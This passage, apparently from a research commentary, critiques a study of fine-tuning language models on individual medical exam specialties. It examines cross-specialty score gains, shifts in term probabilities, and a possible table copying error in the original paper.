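| Bio-Medical-LLaMA 3 8B | 71.0 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 82.3 |

The eight models scored, on average, only about 1 point higher after training on the tested specialty than after training on a different one. Llama 3.1 gained the same amount, about 6 points, from either kind of training. The two Llama 2 models got worse after training on any single specialty.

Yan and colleagues emphasise a different result, that the best model for a specialty was usually one trained on another. Llama 3.1 scored 69.9% on cardiology after neurology training and 69.3% after cardiology training, for example. But the cardiology test has only 80 questions, so this difference is less than one question. Looking only at the winner is also a weak test, because with six competitors, the matching model would win only about 17% of the time if specialty made no difference. It actually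 won about 30% of the time. (They also write that none of the Llama 3.1 models was best on its own specialty, but their table shows the neurology model ahead on neurology, with 76.9%.)

Mistral v0.1 is an exception. Training on the tested specialty gave it an advantage of more than 4 points, and the matching model was best or tied for best in five of the six specialties. Training on all six specialties also helped most models more than training on one. For Llama 3.1, 913 questions from one specialty worked as well as the full sets of up to 3,000, so the number of questions alone doesn't explain this benefit. Each specialty may have contributed its own knowledge, or the variety itself may have helped.

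### A shift towards medicine, or towards exams

Yan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly moved the models from general text towards medicine and added little specific knowledge. They measured the probability that the models assigned to specialist terms in the test questions before and after training. For Mistral v0.2, the average log-probability rose by about 0.09 for terms from both the training specialty and the other specialties, which makes a typical term about 9% more probable. Training on social-science questions instead lowered the average log-probability by 0.30, making a typical term about 26% less probable, so additional training alone doesn't explain the rise.

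The evidence fits a general shift, but the shift may be towards exam questions rather than medicine. Bio-Medical-LLaMA was already a medical model, so it should have had less to gain from a shift towards medicine, yet it improved by about 8 points, more than Llama 3.1 did. However, Bio-Medical-LLaMA's six baseline scores also appear under Llama 3.1 in another of the paper's tables, so they may be a copying error. Training on medical text without exam questions would help separate the two explanations.

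Answers also didn't always improve when terms became more probable. In Mistral v0.2, all six kinds of specialty training made infectious-disease terms more probable but lowered the model's accuracy on infectious-disease questions, from 48.2% to an average of 42.7%.

The even rise across specialties resembles the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models. This matters for the hypothesis about categories and symptoms because such a shift can strengthen a symptom feature without any change specific to that symptom. The results also show no sign that a broad medical category weakened, though word probabilities are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

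The averages combine diseases, findings and procedures, so they can't show whether symptoms gained more probability than diseases. Yan and colleagues also left out terms shared by four or more specialties, which probably removed common symptoms such as fever. But they linked the terms to SNOMED CT, which separates disorders from findings and arranges both from broad to specific. Restoring the shared terms and averaging each group separately would show whether fine-tuning raised the probability of specific symptoms more than that of broad disease categories.
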